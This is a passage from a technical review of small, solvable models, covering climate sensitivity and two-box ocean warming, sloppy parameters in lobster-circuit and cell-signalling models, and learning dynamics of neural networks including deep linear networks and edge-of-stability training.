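The totals agree far better than the parts because the formulas overstate the surface's share by 13 per cent and understate the atmosphere's by 22 per cent, errors that partly offset each other. Averages along each circle of latitude agree to within 11 per cent. The match is poorer over the Southern Ocean and the interiors of continents. It is also poorer near the poles, where the air often gets warmer with height, while the formulas assume it gets colder.

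The formulas also relied on output from HadGEM2. Most of their inputs came from its run of the pre-industrial climate, but one, the change in the rate at which air cools with height, came from a run with four times as much carbon dioxide. To predict the map for a new climate model, someone would have to guess this input or run the model first. The global figure depends much less on such details, so the small model comes closer to predicting it in advance.

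### From two degrees to three

The IPCC's 2021 assessment put climate sensitivity very likely between 2 and 5 °C, and the central estimate has stayed near 3 °C for decades. Jeevanjee regards his 2 °C as a lower bound because the column leaves out several effects that probably reduce λ. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water, which lowers λ by 0.3 to 0.4. Extra water vapour absorbs more sunlight, which lowers it by about 0.25, and bright low clouds over the subtropical oceans probably shrink, which lowers it by about 0.2. Subtracting these from 2.0 leaves roughly 1.2, which gives a sensitivity of 3.7/1.2, or 3.1 °C. By this count, clouds and surface reflectivity make up about two thirds of the correction. All three corrections come from simulations and observations, and nobody has yet derived them by hand.

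The cloud term is also the least certain. Koll and colleagues quote a 2020 assessment led by Steven Sherwood that put the combined effect of all clouds at 0.45 ± 0.33. The same assessment put the total λ at 1.3. If only the cloud term varies within that margin, λ ranges from about 1.0 to 1.6 and the warming from 3.8 down to 2.3 °C.

High clouds show why a theory is hard to develop. They cover about 18 per cent of the planet, and their tops are at about 220 K. They seem to rise as the climate warms, keeping their tops at nearly the same temperature, for reasons related to Simpson's law. Clouds that behave this way hide 18 per cent of the clear-sky response, lowering λ from 2.0 to about 1.6. But a cloud top at 220 K emits only 133 watts per square metre, about half as much as the clear sky around it. If high clouds shrank by just 0.3 percentage points of the Earth's surface for each degree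 of warming, the extra emission would cancel this reduction in λ. Most researchers expect some shrinkage, but no theory is good enough to predict how much.

Stevens and Kluft (2023), in *A colorful look at climate sensitivity*, use a different method to reach about 3 °C. Their clear-sky formula gives 2.3 °C. Thick clouds cover about 60 per cent of the planet and hide the surface's response to warming, but clouds also reduce the forcing by about a quarter. If the cloud tops did not warm, these two effects would nearly double the sensitivity. But if the tops warm about half as much as the surface, they emit enough extra radiation to cancel this increase. Stevens and Kluft adopt roughly this second assumption, which they admit is crude, and call the net effect of clouds "ambiguous, if not moderating". Darker ground and water then raise the sensitivity by a third, to about 3.1 °C.

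Both calculations give about 3 °C of warming, although clouds add to the warming in one and have no effect in the other. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence for either treatment of clouds. The two treatments differ over quantities that satellites can measure, most importantly how much cloud tops warm when the surface does.

The clear-sky value also helps explain the extreme versions of HadAM3. A sensitivity of 11.5 °C requires a λ of about 0.3, so something in those versions must have cancelled most of the 2.0 that fixed relative humidity would give. Clouds could account for part of the reduction. Or relative humidity may not have stayed fixed, which would fit the explanation that rising plumes carried unusual amounts of moisture to great heights. The small model cannot distinguish these possibilities, but it gives modellers a reason to check the humidity of the upper air.

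### Fast and slow warming

Climate sensitivity describes the end of the warming, which takes many centuries because the ocean absorbs so much heat. The usual small model for the course of the warming has two boxes, an upper layer of ocean about 50 metres deep and a deep ocean of about 2,500 metres. Call their warming T₁ and T₂. Then

C₁ dT₁/dt = Q − λT₁ − γ(T₁ − T₂)

C₂ dT₂/dt = γ(T₁ − T₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the heat capacities of the two layers and γ is the heat that passes downwards for each degree of difference between them, about 0.7 watts per square metre.

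The deep ocean has 50 times the heat capacity of the upper layer, so one can solve the equations almost separately. In the first years T₂ is close to zero, and the upper layer approaches a warming of Q/(λ + γ) with a time constant of C₁/(λ + γ), or about 3 years. From then on it stays nearly in balance while the deep ocean catches up. Setting the left side of the first equation to zero and putting the resulting T₁ into the second shows that the deep ocean approaches Q/λ with a time constant of C₂(λ + γ)/(λγ), or about 700 years. With Q = 3.7 and λ = 1.3, a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide gives these values:

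| Years after doubling | Surface warming (°C) | Deep-ocean warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Final state | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Most of the surface warming comes within a decade because the upper layer is shallow. The warming then pauses well short of its final value because the surface loses heat both to space and to the cold water below.

Modellers measure the early stage in a full climate model by raising carbon dioxide 1 per cent a year until it has doubled, after about 70 years. The warming at that point is the transient climate response, which the IPCC put at 1.8 °C in 2021. The two-box formula Q/(λ + γ) gives 1.85 °C. Jeevanjee cites studies from 2010 and 2013, the first led by Held, in which the formula matched the transient response of comprehensive models fairly well. It can also reproduce past warming, and the IPCC has used box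 models to emulate its largest simulations. However, modellers obtain γ by fitting it to those simulations, and nobody has a good way to calculate it from physics. The two-box model explains why warming has a fast and a slow stage, but when used to estimate the amount of warming, it is partly a surrogate for the larger models.

Its algebra also shows a case of equifinality. *The physics of climate change* (Jeevanjee, 2018), an earlier set of lecture notes, sets both λ and γ to 1.0, while Jeevanjee's later article uses 1.3 and 0.7. Both pairs add up to 2.0, so with the same forcing they give the same warming over the first decades, 1.85 °C, but the final warming is 3.7 °C with the first pair and 2.8 °C with the second. Surface temperature records from those decades could not distinguish the two pairs, but measurements of the heat entering the deep ocean could, since that is about 1.9 watts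 per square metre with the first pair and about 1.3 with the second.

If γ is zero, the upper layer has no deep ocean beneath it and its warming follows a single exponential curve with a time constant of C₁/λ. The climateprediction.net runs used this set-up, and the team fitted this curve to them. The time constant grows as λ shrinks. For a layer 50 metres deep, it is about 6 years in the standard version of the model and about 20 years in a version with a sensitivity of 11.5 °C. Fifteen simulated years would cover about 90 per cent of the warming in the standard version but only half in the high-sensitivity one, so estimates of the highest sensitivities depended most on the fitted curve.

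### Regional warming

A single column has one surface temperature, so it cannot show where the warming will be strongest. Giving each place its own column does not solve the problem. The Arctic is warming faster than the tropics, but when Stevens and Kluft used separate columns, with transparent clouds and an unchanging surface, they got a warming of 0.9 °C over the South Pole and 4.1 °C just north of the equator. Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. Polar air contains little vapour, so the surface loses heat easily, and the forcing is weaker there because the surface is not much warmer than the stratosphere.

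When Stevens and Kluft added clouds whose tops stay at a fixed temperature, the pattern reversed and the poles became more sensitive. The pattern also depends on melting ice and on heat carried by winds, but separate columns exchange no heat. They are even less adequate for rainfall, which depends on where the winds take the moisture. Regional projections still have to come from full simulations.

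## Which parameters matter in a three-neuron circuit and a cell-signalling model

In the two-box climate model, different pairs of values for λ and γ can fit the same temperature record. Biologists face a larger version of this problem, because their models of nerve circuits and living cells often have dozens of parameters that are hard to measure. They have developed a theory of which parameters matter and a method for deriving a small model from a large one.

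### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

A small cluster of nerve cells drives the muscles of a lobster's stomach. Some of these cells form the pyloric circuit, which repeats a pattern of three bursts about every 1.5 seconds. A group of pacemaker neurons fires first, then a neuron called LP, then several neurons called PY.

While the pacemaker fires, it inhibits LP and PY through connections called synapses, silencing them. When the inhibition wears off, they rebound with bursts of their own. Both neurons receive fast and slow inhibition, but in the animal LP receives mostly fast inhibition and PY mostly slow, so LP recovers first.

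Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely the properties of a lobster's neurons and synapses must be tuned to produce this rhythm. They simulated the circuit with seven synapses and three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker group, LP and all the PY cells. Each model neuron had eight conductances, which set how easily particular ions cross its membrane. The team picked five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, choosing ones that behaved like the real cells but differed widely in their conductances. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to the strongest that could make any difference, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, which took several months.

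Of these circuits, 4,047,375, or 20 per cent, produced the three bursts in the right order. The team took 15 measures of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts, from recordings of 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, 2.2 per cent of the total, each of the 15 measures fell within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters.

The circuits that passed this stricter test had very different parameters. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Prinz and colleagues then picked three circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, that matched them to within 10 per cent on all 15 measures. Even within these groups, most synapses varied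 over the full range. When different combinations of parts do the same job, biologists call it degeneracy and climate modellers call it equifinality.

The strength of a single synapse rarely explains the rhythm by itself, because its effect depends on the other synapses and on the neurons. Circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced quite different patterns, many of which had no obvious explanation. Single parameters can still explain particular aspects of the rhythm. For example, the fast, medium and slow groups used different pacemaker neurons, so the pacemaker largely sets the length of the cycle.

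Averaging the parameters of good circuits can also mislead. Suppose a circuit works whenever the strengths of two synapses multiply to 100. Strengths of 1 and 100 work, and so do 100 and 1, but averaging them gives 50.5 and 50.5, which multiply to about 2,550. A biologist who measures each conductance in a different animal and builds a model from the averages may get a circuit that no animal has and that does not work. Marder and three colleagues had already reported a failure of averaging in a model of a single neuron in 2002.

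The simulations show how much lobsters could differ, but not that they actually differ that much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary so widely and whether a database of simulations can settle the matter. However, experimenters had found that the conductances of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. Prinz and colleagues also acknowledged that their test was incomplete. A real circuit must keep working when chemical signals alter its neurons and synapses, and many of the 452,516 simulated circuits might fail under those conditions.

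Later simulations have produced similar variety. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, which uses simpler model neurons, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range across circuits with similar rhythms. But the rhythm is more sensitive to some parameters than to others. The main result of one study of an extended version of the 2004 model is also its title, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*.

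### Stiff and sloppy directions

A two-parameter example shows how a model can be sensitive to each of its parameters and yet allow them to vary widely together. Let y be the sum of two decaying quantities,

y(t) = e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t)

and suppose someone measures it once, at t = 1. If both rates are 1.1, y is 0.666. Moving the rates apart, to 1.0 and 1.2, raises y by only 0.5 per cent. Moving both to 1.2 lowers it by 9.5 per cent, although each rate again changes by just 0.1. The measurement therefore says a lot about the sum of the rates and almost nothing about their difference.

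For a model with many parameters θ and many outputs y, the sensitivity matrix H contains the same information. Apart from constant factors, its entry for parameters i and j is

H_ij = Σ_m (∂y_m/∂log θ_i)(∂y_m/∂log θ_j)

where the sum runs over all outputs. The logarithms make this a matter of relative changes, so that parameters with different units are comparable. The eigenvectors of H are directions in the space of parameters, each of which changes the parameters together in fixed proportions. A small step along an eigenvector changes the outputs by the length of the step times the square root of the eigenvalue. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff and those with small ones sloppy.

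In the example, both derivatives are −1.1 × e^(−1.1), or −0.366, so all four entries of H are 0.134. The eigenvalue is 0.268 for raising both rates together and zero for raising one while lowering the other. The matrix describes only very small steps, so the actual change in the sloppy direction is 0.5 per cent rather than zero.

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, calculated this matrix for 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms, with from about ten to more than 200 parameters each. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so a step in the sloppiest direction had to be over 1,000 times as long as one in the stiffest to have the same effect. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between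 important and unimportant combinations of parameters.

A model fitted to data can therefore make useful predictions even when its individual parameters are poorly known. Kevin Brown and colleagues fitted a 48-parameter model of how rat cells respond to growth factors to 68 data points. Afterwards, every parameter was still uncertain by a factor of more than 50. Yet the model predicted how the cells would respond to interventions precisely enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of the predictions. The data had fixed the stiff combinations of parameters, and the predictions depended mostly on those.

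Measuring the parameters one by one can work less well. An error in a single value usually has a component in a stiff direction, so one poorly known parameter can spoil the predictions even if all the others are accurate. Gutenkunst and colleagues found this in the growth-factor model and advised modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameters.

The sensitivity matrix cannot fully account for the pyloric database, because it describes small changes around one parameter setting and the working circuits have settings that are far apart. In the growth-factor model, however, Gutenkunst and colleagues report that the sloppy directions found with the matrix also appear when the parameters vary widely. Along a long sloppy direction, large changes in some parameters would compensate for large changes in others, as Prinz and colleagues found.

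### From 48 parameters to 12

A sloppy model usually can't be simplified just by deleting parameters, because its sloppy directions usually mix many parameters, and the model may be sensitive to each of these on its own. Fixing a sloppy combination doesn't simplify the equations either. Transtrum and Qiu (2014), in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries*, found a way around this by following a sloppy direction as far as it goes.

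Their method treats the predictions from each setting of the parameters as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible settings form a surface called the model manifold. For a sloppy model, this surface is like a ribbon, long in a few directions and extremely narrow in others. Every point on a narrow ribbon is close to an edge, so the models on the edge can approximate the rest. They are also simpler, because an edge usually corresponds to an extreme case, such as a reaction that never happens or one that finishes instantly.

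To find an edge, Transtrum and Qiu calculate the sloppiest direction at the current parameter values. A computer then follows the straightest path across the surface in that direction. At first nearly all the parameters may change along the path, but near the edge the pattern becomes simple. For example, one parameter may approach zero, or two may approach infinity at a fixed ratio. A person takes this limit in the equations by hand, which removes one parameter, and refits the new model to the predictions of the old one. The procedure then repeats from the smaller model.

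For the sum of two exponentials, Transtrum (2017), in *The Manifold Boundary Approximation Method (MBAM)*, lists three edges. One rate can go to zero, one can go to infinity, or the two can become equal. Starting from rates of 1.0 and 1.2, the nearby edge is the one where they are equal, and the small model is 2e^(−kt). With k = 1.1, the ratio of the original to the small model is

(e^(−t) + e^(−1.2t)) / 2e^(−1.1t) = cosh(0.1t)

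This is 1.005 at t = 1 and 1.13 at t = 5. The small model is therefore good for early measurements but would fail for late ones, if someone could still measure y after it fell below 1 per cent of its starting value.

Limits can also combine parameters. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, works through a model of biological adaptation in which a substance A produces a substance B that suppresses it:

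dA/dt = (1 − A) − k₂AB

dB/dt = k₁A(1 − B)

Both substances start at zero. Along one sloppy direction k₁ goes to zero and k₂ to infinity. B then becomes tiny, but its effect on A does not, because k₂ multiplies it. Writing C for k₂B, the equations become

dA/dt = (1 − A) − AC

dC/dt = k₁k₂A

Only the product k₁k₂ is left, so making B a tenth as fast and ten times as potent changes nothing. Averaging fails when parameters compensate for each other in this way. Another edge of the same model, where k₁ goes to infinity and B is always 1, gives a different small model, so the result depends on which edge one chooses. Transtrum reports that in models with many parameters, such choices have little effect on the final result.

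Transtrum and Qiu mainly tested the method on the growth-factor model of Brown and colleagues. That model already contained the simplifications a specialist would normally make, but the method still reduced it from 48 parameters to 12 and from 15 independent equations to 6. The smaller model fits the same data and makes the same predictions. The method produced the same small model when it started from other parameter values that fitted about equally well.

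The result also has a biological meaning. In the original model, a protein called C3G affects another called Erk through a chain of three intermediate proteins, Rap1, BRaf and Mek, and this chain has eight parameters. In the small model C3G acts on Erk directly, with a single parameter φ. Written in shorter symbols, it is

φ = (a₁/A₁) · (B₁/b₁) · a₂ · (B₂/b₂)

Here a₁ is the rate at which Rap1 switches on BRaf, a₂ is the rate at which BRaf switches on Mek, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates at which the cell switches BRaf and Mek off. The capital letters are the concentrations at which the corresponding reactions run at half speed. The formula lets us predict the effect of changing a parameter without rerunning the model. For instance, halving a₁ should weaken the influence of C3G on Erk as much as doubling b₁ does, and a drug that halves b₁ should cancel the effect of a mutation that halves a₁.

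The method works only if the model is sloppy and its surface has edges and corners that correspond to limits. It does not apply, for example, to a polynomial whose squared coefficients must add up to less than 1, because the possible predictions form a smooth ellipsoid with no corners. It also needs the full model throughout, since the computer must recalculate the sensitivities many times along each path. Beyond what reruns provide, it gives an explanation that a biologist can read. Petrie, Bjork and Transtrum applied it to another signalling system, the Wnt pathway, in *Can model reduction replace expert intuition for modeling complex biological systems?* and got models much like those that experts had proposed.

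### Does sloppiness come from the model or the data?

Critics have challenged the claim that sloppiness is universal in biological models, mainly because H depends on what one measures. In the example of the two exponentials, if an experimenter could measure the two decaying quantities separately at t = 1, both diagonal entries of H would be 0.134 and the others would be zero. The eigenvalues would then be equal and the sloppy direction would disappear, even though the rates and the decay law had not changed.

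Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, studied the effect with artificial sensitivities for 30 parameters and 100 measurements. The eigenvalues spanned about one order of magnitude when the sensitivities were random and unrelated, but more than four when each measurement resembled the one before, as happens if an experimenter samples a slow process at short intervals. Gutenkunst and colleagues had assumed continuous measurement, the extreme case of this similarity. For a standard test model, Tönsing and colleagues also designed experiments that brought the eigenvalues within three orders of magnitude, their limit for calling a model non-sloppy.

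It may still be possible to estimate the parameters of a sloppy model, as *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) points out. Sloppiness concerns the ratio of the eigenvalues, while the precision of an estimate depends on their absolute size and on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the eigenvalues are 10¹² and 10⁶, the ratio is a million, but the error in the less precisely known combination of parameters is only about 0.1 per cent.

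*The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) accepts this distinction but warns against relying on better experiments to fix every parameter. Every model omits some processes, and an experiment chosen because it is sensitive to a sloppy combination of parameters may also be sensitive to an omitted process. The model may then no longer fit. This seems a good reason not to pursue parameter values for their own sake, but it does not support the claim of universality.

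The eigenvalues also depend on how one expresses the parameters. Unless an eigenvalue is zero, one can always make them all equal by choosing new parameters, each a combination of the old ones in suitable units. Transtrum replies that the surface of predictions stays the same. A modeller who uses rates may describe an edge as a rate going to zero, and one who uses time constants will describe it as a time constant going to infinity, but the model on that edge is the same.

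This reply does not cover the choice of measurements, which does change the surface. Users of the method make that choice openly by listing the predictions the small model must preserve. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* returns to the growth-factor model with a different list. One growth factor raises Erk activity briefly and another raises it for a long time, and preserving only this contrast leads to a different small model from the one with 12 parameters. Whether a parameter matters therefore depends on which predictions one wants. Similarly, the pacemaker in the pyloric circuit matters for the length of the cycle.

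### Training paths of neural networks

The weights of a neural network with several layers can also change in some directions without affecting its output. For example, if neurons replace negative values with zero, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Transtrum lists neural networks among the models that have suitable edges. But a network with a million weights has a sensitivity matrix with 10¹² entries, and a method that removes one parameter at a time would need very many steps.

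Researchers studying deep networks have instead measured predictions during training. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations differed in network design and size, training algorithm, learning rate and random starting weights, among other things. The team saved each network about 70 times during training and had 151,407 snapshots after discarding faulty runs.

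They described each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes for each of the 50,000 training images. The ten probabilities must add up to 1, so only nine can vary independently, and each snapshot is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Networks with different weights, or even different numbers of weights, can be compared in this space. The team calculated the distance between every pair of snapshots and looked for a map with few dimensions that preserved these distances. By their measure, three dimensions preserved 76 per cent of the structure and 50 preserved 98 per cent. For 792 snapshots on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, three dimensions preserved 84 per cent and 50 preserved 96 per cent.

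A network's design had the most influence on its path, followed by the training algorithm and the number of examples per step. A larger network followed much the same path as a smaller one of similar design, but got further in the same number of steps. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path when trained on the correct ones.

Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because nearly all the networks start by giving every class about the same probability, and those that train well end with nearly the same correct answers. The similarity of their paths between these points is more informative, because the paths could have differed and none follows the most direct route. Networks that share this surface still differ in ways that matter in practice. The typical error on new images was 9.6 per cent for the large networks of a design called ResNet and 39.7 per cent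 for the simplest design, although both fitted the training images almost perfectly. On new images, three dimensions preserved only 63 per cent of the structure.

In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue that the low dimension comes from the data. It cannot come from a lack of flexibility, because large networks can fit even random labels. The paper analyses a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs and whose training equations have an exact solution. The correlations between the inputs split the data into patterns, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the model learns it. In photographs, text and sound recordings, a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest.

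Suppose each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, the largest is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. Each training step multiplies the error in each pattern by 1 minus half its eigenvalue. After 100 steps, the error has almost gone in the first two patterns and has fallen by 39 per cent in the third, 5 per cent in the fourth and 0.5 per cent in the fifth. The predictions have moved in about three dimensions, however many inputs the model has. Training for ten times as long adds roughly one more dimension. Mao and colleagues find that the spread of the random starting weights also matters, because the paths scatter when that spread is wide compared with the weights to be learned.

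Placing linear models and deep networks on one map supports the comparison between them. Linear models trained on CIFAR-10 follow paths similar to those of deep networks, though the linear models never fit the images perfectly. A map built from the linear models alone preserves the distances among all the networks almost as well as a map built from all of them. It preserves the distances among the deep networks alone less well, so some of their behaviour during training has no counterpart in the linear model.

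## Solvable equations for how a network learns

The linear model that Mao and colleagues analysed has a single layer of weights, and its predictions improve from the first training step. Networks with several layers often learn less evenly, and their loss can stay almost level for a long time before dropping suddenly. The simplest model that behaves this way has two layers of weights and can still be solved on paper.

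### Two layers without nonlinearities

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinear functions. Each neuron passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged, so with two layers of weights, written as matrices W₁ and W₂, the output for an input x is

y = W₂W₁x

The product of two matrices is another matrix, so this network's output is linear in its input, and it cannot compute anything that a single layer could not. Its learning equations are still nonlinear in the weights, because the gradient for W₁ contains W₂ and the gradient for W₂ contains W₁. Rhee, in *The Learning Mechanics Introduction to Neural Networks*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a toy model of deep learning should keep at least one feature that makes real networks hard to analyse. The deep linear network keeps the coupling between layers.

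Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations. The idea is easiest to see with one weight per layer. A network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it should learn to multiply by s. If the only training input is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½(s − ab)². With a small learning rate one can treat training as smooth motion, known as gradient flow:

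da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other one, so if both are tiny, neither moves much. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab then follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor u makes the start slow and the factor s − u makes the end slow. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

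u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value. Setting u to s/2 gives the time at which the network is halfway there, ln(s/u₀ − 1)/2s. From u₀ = 0.001, this is 1.04 for s = 4 and 3.45 for s = 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, those times correspond to about 104 and 345 steps.

A larger network follows the same equation once for each of several patterns. Saxe and colleagues find these patterns by splitting up the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs (a singular value decomposition). Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and a number s measures the strength of the link. Suppose a network has to learn two items, A and B, each with its own input neuron. The two outputs should be 2.5 and 1.5 for A, and 1.5 and 2.5 for B. One pattern, with s = 4, represents what the items have in common and contributes 2 to every output.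 The other, with s = 1, represents the difference between them and adds or subtracts 0.5. If both patterns start at 0.001, training goes as follows.

| t | Common pattern (s = 4) | Difference (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
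| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss hardly changes at first, then falls by more than 90 per cent, and then nearly stops falling. During this second plateau the network gives about 2 for every output, treating A and B as the same, and it learns to tell them apart only later. Someone watching the loss between t = 1.5 and t = 2 might conclude that training had finished, but the weaker pattern has been growing steadily since the start, from a value too small to matter.

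Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus. If u₀ is a millionth instead of a thousandth, the halfway times become 1.90 and 6.91, so the gap between them doubles. For each pattern, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 2.2/s, whatever the starting value.

### The assumptions, and what happens without them

Four assumptions make the patterns independent and the curve this simple. The learning rate must be small. The inputs must be whitened, meaning rescaled and recombined so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. The starting weights must be aligned with the patterns, so that each pattern has its own route through the hidden layer and does not affect the others. The two layers must start with equal strength.

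Whitening shows where the order of learning comes from. In the model of Mao and colleagues, some patterns came first because the inputs varied more in those directions. Whitened inputs remove that difference, and a single layer then learns every pattern at the same speed, getting halfway at t = 0.69 whatever the value of s. The ordering in the table is therefore due to the second layer. Saxe and colleagues give a general equation for D layers of weights,

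du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)

which one can solve for the halfway times, again with the product starting at 0.001:

| Layers of weights | s = 4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 9.14 |

The equal start matters because the factor in front of s − u is in general a² + b², which equals 2u only when a and b are equal. If a starts at 2 and b at zero, the product is still zero but the factor is already 4, so learning begins at once with no plateau. Some very wide networks start in a similar state. The S-shaped curve therefore depends on all the weights being small at the start.

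Alignment is the least realistic assumption, since nobody knows the patterns before training. From a random start, the patterns compete for the same hidden neurons and learning takes longer. Saxe and colleagues ran 100 simulations from small random weights and found that the formula was still a reasonable approximation. Baldi and Hornik had already shown in 1989 that where training ends does not depend on alignment. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are patterns, it learns the strongest patterns. All the other resting points are saddles, where the loss is flat but decreases in some direction, so training can slow down there but does not stop permanently.

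The theory also implies that depth need not slow learning much if the product of the weights starts near 1 instead of near zero. Saxe and colleagues did this simply by making each layer's starting weights a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates its input without stretching it. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, deep linear networks that started this way needed no more training steps as layers were added, whereas networks with ordinary random weights, suitably scaled, needed more and more.

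### Does this happen in nonlinear networks?

Saxe and colleagues compared their predicted learning curves with those of a network whose neurons apply the tanh function, which is nearly a straight line close to zero and levels off further out. The task in both cases was to learn 1,000 properties of 32 items. The items formed a family tree with five levels, so close relatives shared most of their properties. In such data, the strongest patterns separate the main branches, and weaker ones separate the smaller branches. The nonlinear network learned the patterns in the predicted order, and its curves were similar but somewhat delayed.

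The paper cautions that this similarity probably depends on the task. Small weights keep tanh neurons in their nearly linear range, so the linear theory should work early in training, but there is no such reason to trust it later.

Other evidence concerns the order of learning more than the exact curves. Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants learn concepts, starting with broad distinctions and moving to finer ones. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field's history, deep linear networks reproduce much of this qualitatively, including some characteristic mistakes. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complicated ones. They add that greater depth, smaller starting weights and more noise in training all strengthen the tendency to learn a few patterns at a time. The first two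 effects follow from the formulas above.

A linear network still cannot represent most of what people want networks to learn. Suppose the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two switches is on. Neither switch alone gives any information about the answer, so the correlation is zero, every pattern has s = 0, and the linear network learns nothing. A nonlinear network can learn this rule, but the theory cannot predict when, because the relevant pattern is not in the correlation matrix. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) partly fills this gap for networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero. Such a neuron is linear whenever its input is positive, so the paper builds its theory from linear modules and calculates how each one learns.

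### The edge of stability

Gradient flow assumes a small learning rate, and in practice that assumption often fails. The network with a single weight and the loss (2w − 6)² diverged at any learning rate above 0.25, because gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature (the second derivative of the loss), which is 8 here.

The same rule holds for any quadratic loss. If L = ½Sx², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so x diverges if the curvature S exceeds 2/η. For η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190 the factor is −0.9, and x changes sign at every step but shrinks. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large. A loss with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. The largest curvature, which is the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives,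 is called the sharpness. A smooth loss is approximately quadratic close to any point, so one would expect training to fail wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Jeremy Cohen and four colleagues reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. They called this the edge of stability.

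The network with two weights shows how training can survive. Let s = 4. Any pair of weights whose product is 4 fits perfectly, and at such a solution the sharpness is a² + b². That is 8 for the weights 2 and 2 but 17 for the weights 4 and 1. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it never moves from the sharp solution to the flat one. Real steps do not keep it constant. If r is the current error, s − ab, each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly

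1 − η²r²

so as long as the network oscillates around the answer, its weights become more equal. Start close to 4 and 1, with an error of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.125, which puts the limit at 16. The error changes sign at every step and grows, reaching about 0.84 after 24 steps. By then the weights are equal enough for the oscillation to die down, and they settle where the sharpness is about 15. The instability has removed its own cause. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, analysed another simple function rigorously and explained why training on it ends with the sharpness just below 2/η.

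Damian, Nichani and Lee showed in 2023 that the same thing happens for a general loss. Their argument keeps one more term of the Taylor expansion than usual. Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance x along the sharpest direction. The gradient there contains a term that makes them jump back and forth, as in the quadratic case. It also contains the term

½x² ∇S

where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. Because x is squared, this term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so it does not cancel as the weights jump. Every oscillation pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and large oscillations push much harder than small ones.

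### Averaging out the oscillations

Following these oscillations in detail is hopeless in most networks. Often several directions are at the limit together and affect each other, and the result can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up on the individual steps and asked where the weights go on average. The jumps themselves average to zero, but the push towards lower sharpness does not, so the averaged weights follow

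dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ² ∇S]

where time is now counted in steps and σ² is the average of x². At first σ² is unknown. But if the sharpness stays at 2/η, the push from the oscillations must exactly balance the tendency of training to increase it, and only one value does this:

σ² = 2 (−∇L · ∇S) / |∇S|²

The authors call the resulting smooth path a central flow. Below the limit σ² is zero, and the path is ordinary gradient flow.

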